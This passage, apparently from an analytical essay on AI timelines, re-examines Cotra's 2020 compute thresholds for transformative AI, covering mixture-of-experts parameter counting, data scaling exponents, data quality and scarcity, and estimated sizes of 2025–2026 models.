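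None of these calculations uses a data exponent, because the model tracks training compute and software efficiency without dividing compute between parameters and data. Lifland notes the model's implicit assumption that data progress keeps pace with algorithmic progress. He guesses that modelling data separately would make the dates slightly later, at least if developers cannot fully rely on synthetic (AI-generated) training data.

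A new scaling law could still affect the forecast by changing how quickly effective compute grows. If developers found a better split between model size and data, software efficiency would rise and the milestones would come sooner. If models needed more data than developers could obtain, growth would slow and the milestones would come later, as they do in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* when compute grows more slowly. In either case, the level of ability that defines each milestone would stay the same.

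## What size and data requirement mean for the models of 2025 and 2026

Every forecast so far has used a single number for a model's size. That works for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Mixture-of-experts models, now a dominant design for large language models, use only some of their parameters on each token. Their total and active parameter counts can differ by a factor of 30, so the law D = K × P^α gives very different data requirements depending on which count P stands for.

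### Two ways to count parameters

Each block of an ordinary transformer contains a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces most of these networks with large sets of alternative networks called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts, picks the best few and combines their outputs. The total parameter count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used for a given token.

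Training compute depends on the active count:

C ≈ 6 × P(active) × D

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared this rule with a detailed count of arithmetic operations and found that the two agreed closely at every level of sparsity (the share of experts that are inactive).

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how much the choice matters. It has 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*, 2025), which works out to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table compares its training data with the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

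| Meaning of P | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Data required at 20 per parameter | Data used, relative to requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 32 billion | 484 | 640 billion tokens | 24 times |
| Total | 1 trillion | 15.5 | 20 trillion tokens | 0.8 times |

By one count Kimi K2 had far more data than it needed, and by the other it had slightly too little.

Neither the active nor the total parameter count measures what a sparse model can do. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters that matched a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, using less than a seventh of the compute. A forecaster could use the size of the equivalent dense model, but that size would vary with the compute budget even for a single design, because the advantage of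 sparse models grew with compute in these experiments.

A compute budget also doesn't determine the total parameter count. Abnar and colleagues trained models with up to 98 percent of their experts idle, on budgets of up to 10^21 FLOP. At each budget, greater sparsity raised the best total size, lowered the best active size and reduced the loss. Sarkar, Tang and Zha found the same pattern in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), which tested models with up to 79 billion total parameters. The highest sparsity they tested was always the best, so counting FLOP alone gave no reason to stop adding experts.

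Inactive experts still take up memory, and sending tokens to the right experts takes time, so a very sparse model leaves chips idle. When Sarkar and colleagues fixed the number of chips and the training time instead of the FLOP, predicted loss was 0.031 lower at a moderately high sparsity than at the maximum. The best total size therefore depends on memory and network speed, neither of which appears in the 2020 forecast.

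### A larger coefficient and an uncertain exponent

Tian and colleagues also measured how dense and sparse models trained on the same text should divide compute between size and data. Their sparse models used 4 of 64 experts for each token, plus one that was always on. The researchers measured size as compute per token, which the rule of six operations converts into active parameters.

| At a budget of 10^22 FLOP | Dense | Sparse |
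|---|---|---|
| s (share of growth going to size) | 0.542 | 0.510 |
| Data exponent α | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Best active size | 9.3 billion | 5.2 billion |
| Best amount of data | 180 billion tokens | 323 billion tokens |
| Tokens per active parameter | 19 | 62 |

The budget in the table is about 30 times the largest budget in the fit. At that largest fitted budget, the best sparse model had about 0.9 billion active parameters and needed 2.4 times as much data as a dense model with the same number of active parameters. This 2.4-fold increase is a change in the coefficient K and lies within the range of the experiments. The higher exponent adds another factor of 4.5 only when the two laws are extrapolated to 3 × 10^14 active parameters, the size in Cotra's central estimate.

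The evidence for the larger coefficient is much stronger than the evidence for a different exponent. The two values of s differ by only 0.03, not much more than the difference Porian and colleagues found between two collections of web text. Sarkar and colleagues report constants that imply an α of only about 0.5 when sparsity stays at 95 percent, but they note that several of those constants can shift together without worsening the fit. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, recommends growing data and active size together and identifies conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants.

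### From 20 tokens per parameter to 240

The best-known recent estimates of the ratio come from the forecaster Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). Nesov starts from Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, then cites the report on Meta's Llama 3 405B, a dense model, for a measured optimum of 40 at 4 × 10^25 FLOP. He reads from a plot by Abnar and colleagues that a model using an eighth of its parameters needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one using a thirty-second needs about six times as many. Multiplying these by 40 gives about 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

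The rise from 20 to 40 tokens per parameter could come from either α or K. Compute rose 67-fold between the two measurements, and the training text also changed. If the exponent caused the whole increase, α would be about 1.4. If the text caused it, α could still be 1, with K twice as large. Extrapolating from Llama 3's size to 3 × 10^14 parameters gives 1.6 × 10^17 tokens in the first case and 1.2 × 10^16 in the second. An exponent of 1.15, the top of the range supported by experiments on dense models, would raise the ratio by only about a third, so most of the doubling probably reflects different data or methods. Nesov suspects that average data quality falls as datasets grow.

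The increase from 40 to 240 compares dense and sparse models at the same compute, so it is a change in the coefficient. It is also an estimate, because the sixfold multiplier comes from training runs of at most 10^21 FLOP, tens of thousands of times smaller than Llama 3's.

How parameters are counted matters more for Cotra's central model than any of these ratios. The table assumes that the sparse models use one-thirtieth of their parameters on each token.

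| What the 3 × 10^14 parameters are | Tokens per active parameter | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dense model, Chinchilla ratio | 20 | 6 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^31 |
| A dense model, Llama 3 ratio | 40 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 2.2 × 10^31 |
| The active part of a sparse model | 240 | 7.2 × 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^32 |
| The whole of a sparse model | 240 | 2.4 × 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^29 |

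The last two rows differ by a factor of 900, whereas raising α from 0.8 to 1 with a trillion-parameter reference model changed the threshold by a factor of three. Cotra derived her parameter count from the brain's computation, which suggests counting only active parameters. But her figure is also close to the number of synapses in the brain, which store what it has learned whether or not they are active, and this suggests counting all parameters.

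### How data quality changes the law

The largest study of data quality and scaling is Ardalani, Kang and colleagues' *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026). They made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They made 14 by filtering the pages, for example by removing duplicates or offensive text, and the other nine by rewriting pages with a language model, sometimes mixing the rewritten pages with the originals. They trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted the loss formula to each dataset separately.

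Both the exponents and the coefficients changed. Among five filtered datasets that Ardalani and colleagues compare in detail, s falls from 0.477 to 0.299, so α rises from 1.1 to 2.3. (The formula in their background section swaps the loss exponents for size and data, but their plots and captions match these values.) At Llama 3.1 405B's compute budget, the best number of tokens per parameter differs by a factor of up to 182 between datasets.

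Taken at face value, this casts doubt on relying on any single exponent. If two laws agree at Llama 3's size but have exponents of 1.1 and 2.3, their data requirements for Cotra's central model differ by a factor of nearly 4,000.

The spread is probably too wide, though. In the same five fits, the unavoidable loss, E, ranges from 0.05 to 0.50, while a fit to unfiltered Common Crawl text elsewhere in the study gives 1.42. Filtering seems unlikely to make web text that much more predictable. When E is too low, the size and data terms account for loss that no model could remove, which distorts their exponents.

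Ardalani and colleagues also found that datasets with higher loss exponents had higher coefficients, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. They describe this as a tension, because a higher exponent lowers the loss and a higher coefficient raises it. The same pattern also arises when curves with different slopes are fitted to similar measurements. The fitted curves therefore differ much less at the model sizes tested than at far larger sizes.

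The best ratio of training tokens to parameters also depends on the task. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) finds that scores on memory tests improve with more parameters, while reasoning scores peak near 20 tokens per parameter. It also finds that among models with the same loss, those that use more experts per token reason better. A data requirement based on loss may therefore be wrong for the abilities a forecaster cares about.

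### Why developers train past the optimum

The compute-optimal ratio minimises training compute, but a developer also needs compute to run the model. Running it takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for every token, so a smaller model uses less compute for as long as people use it. Abnar and colleagues point out that developers have trained many published models on more data than the optimum for this reason.

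Under Epoch AI's refit of the loss formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half as many as Chinchilla, would need 3.6 trillion training tokens to reach the same loss. Training it would take 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 5.9 × 10^23, or 30 percent more, but it would then use 7 × 10^10 fewer FLOP for every token it processed. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, the saving would exceed the extra training compute.

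The smaller model has 104 tokens per parameter, although the same scaling law gives Chinchilla about 20. The token-to-parameter ratios of released models therefore do not measure α or K. Kimi K2 was trained on 484 tokens per active parameter, twice Nesov's estimate of the optimum for a model that sparse. The difference may reflect expected use, better data or an error in the estimate.

### When the text runs out

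Cotra's central model needs 6 × 10^15 tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, far more text than exists. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an estimate of 240 trillion unfiltered tokens for all of Common Crawl before 2023, a twenty-fifth of the requirement. It also reports training sets from 2025 of 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Nesov assumes that developers can find up to 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text.

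Developers can train on the same data several times. Nesov cites a 2023 study in which five passes worked almost as well as five times as much new data, and up to 15 passes still helped somewhat. Reaching 6 × 10^15 tokens would take 30 passes over 200 trillion tokens, and the sparse model with 3 × 10^14 active parameters would need 360. Sparse models are also worse suited to repetition. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that they overfit more than dense models of the same active size.

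A developer short of data would probably train a larger model on less data. Nesov's rule of thumb is to split the shortfall equally between a larger model and repeated data. If the best run would use nine times the available data, the developer makes the model three times larger and trains on the data three times, which keeps compute the same.

This rule changes the data exponent. With unlimited data and an α of 1, the best size and the best amount of data both grow as C^0.5. Once unique data stops growing, the shortfall also grows as C^0.5, and its square root as C^0.25. Size then grows as C^0.75 and training tokens as C^0.25, so

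α = 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3

This is close to the 0.37 that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020, though for an unrelated reason. For a dense model with 3 × 10^14 parameters and 200 trillion unique tokens, the rule gives about three passes over the data, or 6 × 10^14 training tokens, and 1.1 × 10^30 FLOP. The token count and compute are each a tenth of what the Chinchilla ratio gives. A model trained at this lower compute threshold would perform worse than a fully trained one.

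Nesov offers the rule as a loose reading of one 2026 paper and thinks it plausible for up to four or five passes. Video, AI-generated text and practice on tasks could add data, but a token from these sources may not be worth as much as a token of new text.

### Compute that model size does not determine

Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between a model's size and its training compute. After a model has learned to predict text, developers now train it on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. Each token the model generates while attempting a problem takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter to produce and another 6 to train on.

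Model size determines how much compute each token takes in this process, but developers choose how many problems to use, how many attempts to allow and how long each attempt may be. Cotra's formula can include such training through the horizon length, H, but her values for K and α came mostly from language models trained to predict text.

OpenAI's models show the effect on total training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that earlier GPT releases were each about 100 times larger than the last, and that continuing this trend would have required 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5's final training run instead used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI suggested that market pressure left OpenAI too little time for a larger run, and expected spending on training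 runs to rise again once OpenAI learned how to scale up the later stages of training.

The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute in total, including experiments, to develop GPT-5, since its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Threshold forecasts don't count those experiments as training compute.

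Models can also use more compute after training, by writing a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Moonshot's 2026 model *Kimi K3* has 104 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. If it reasons for 48,000 tokens, one answer takes about 10^16 FLOP, as much as Cotra's central model would use in one subjective second. A smaller model can therefore use as much computation on a problem as a brain-sized one, but over many more steps.

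Some abilities seem to depend on this computation as well as on stored knowledge. Abnar and colleagues found that at equal loss, sparser models did worse at reading comprehension, possibly because they do less arithmetic per token. Writing out their reasoning helped sparse models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters. Since developers can get such gains without a larger model or more training data, a threshold based on size and data does not account for them.

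### Current models and the 2020 threshold

Cotra expected that a developer could afford a training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. That was close. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released that year, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and lists it as the largest known run. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their newest models, so outsiders have to infer it. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to train. The estimate assumes a 300-megawatt data centre running for three months at 40 percent of its peak speed. If such a model uses an eighth of its parameters per token and was trained on the amount of data that makes best use of that compute, it has about 1.3 trillion active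 parameters and 10 trillion in total.

Nesov calculates these sizes from the ratio of 120 tokens per active parameter, so they are not independent evidence about scaling. A commenter in the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) doubts that leading models activate as much as an eighth of their parameters, since open models such as Kimi K2 activate about a thirtieth. With a thirtieth active and 240 tokens per active parameter, the same compute would give about 0.95 trillion active parameters but 28 trillion in total, so the active count is the safer estimate.

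| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^24, calculated |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 2.8 trillion | 3 × 10^25, if trained at Kimi K2's ratio |
| Largest models of 2026 | 1.3 trillion, estimated | 10 trillion, estimated | 1.3 × 10^27, estimated |
| Cotra's central model at 20 tokens per parameter | 300 trillion | 300 trillion | 1.1 × 10^31 |

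On these estimates, the largest current models are 30 times smaller than Cotra's hypothetical transformative model by total parameters and 230 times smaller by active parameters. At three or four tokens per subjective second, they perform about 10^13 FLOP per subjective second, which is the bottom of her range for the human brain and a thousandth of what she assumed for the transformative model.

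Cotra's thresholds assume the algorithms of 2020, so comparing them with current training compute requires an adjustment for algorithmic progress. After six years of progress, 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP is equivalent to 8 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms if efficiency doubles every year, 5 × 10^29 at the 2.7-fold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues measured, and 1.3 × 10^33 at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year. All three figures exceed the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28, but only the last exceeds the short horizon median of 10^31. Finnveden's changes to the data law raise the short horizon median to 4 × 10^33, which is above all three. Whether current models have crossed even this lowest neural network threshold therefore depends on both the rate of algorithmic progress and the data requirement.

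Nesov's projections for later models show how much the definition of size will matter. Nesov assumes that developers will switch to models that use a thirtieth of their parameters once new hardware can run them efficiently, and that unique data will stay at 200 trillion tokens.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion |
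| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 | 22 trillion | 650 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

The largest model passes Cotra's 300 trillion parameters between 2028 and 2029 if all its parameters are counted, but the largest model in 2031 still has only a sixth of that number active.

A model's abilities are also getting harder to predict from its training compute. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication *Transformer* that OpenAI probably thought its very large GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Some compute estimates are themselves inferred from a model's abilities, so using them to test how compute relates to ability would be circular. For example, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* bases its estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus on the model's benchmark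 scores.

The clearest evidence of what current models can do comes from AI research, the job that Cotra came to think would be enough to make a model transformative. If METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is right, models far below brain size already do a useful part of that job. They have not taken it over, so a transformative model may still need to be larger. But their usefulness makes it much less likely that a transformative model needs 300 trillion active parameters. A smaller model would require a shorter extrapolation, so changing the exponent would change the threshold less.
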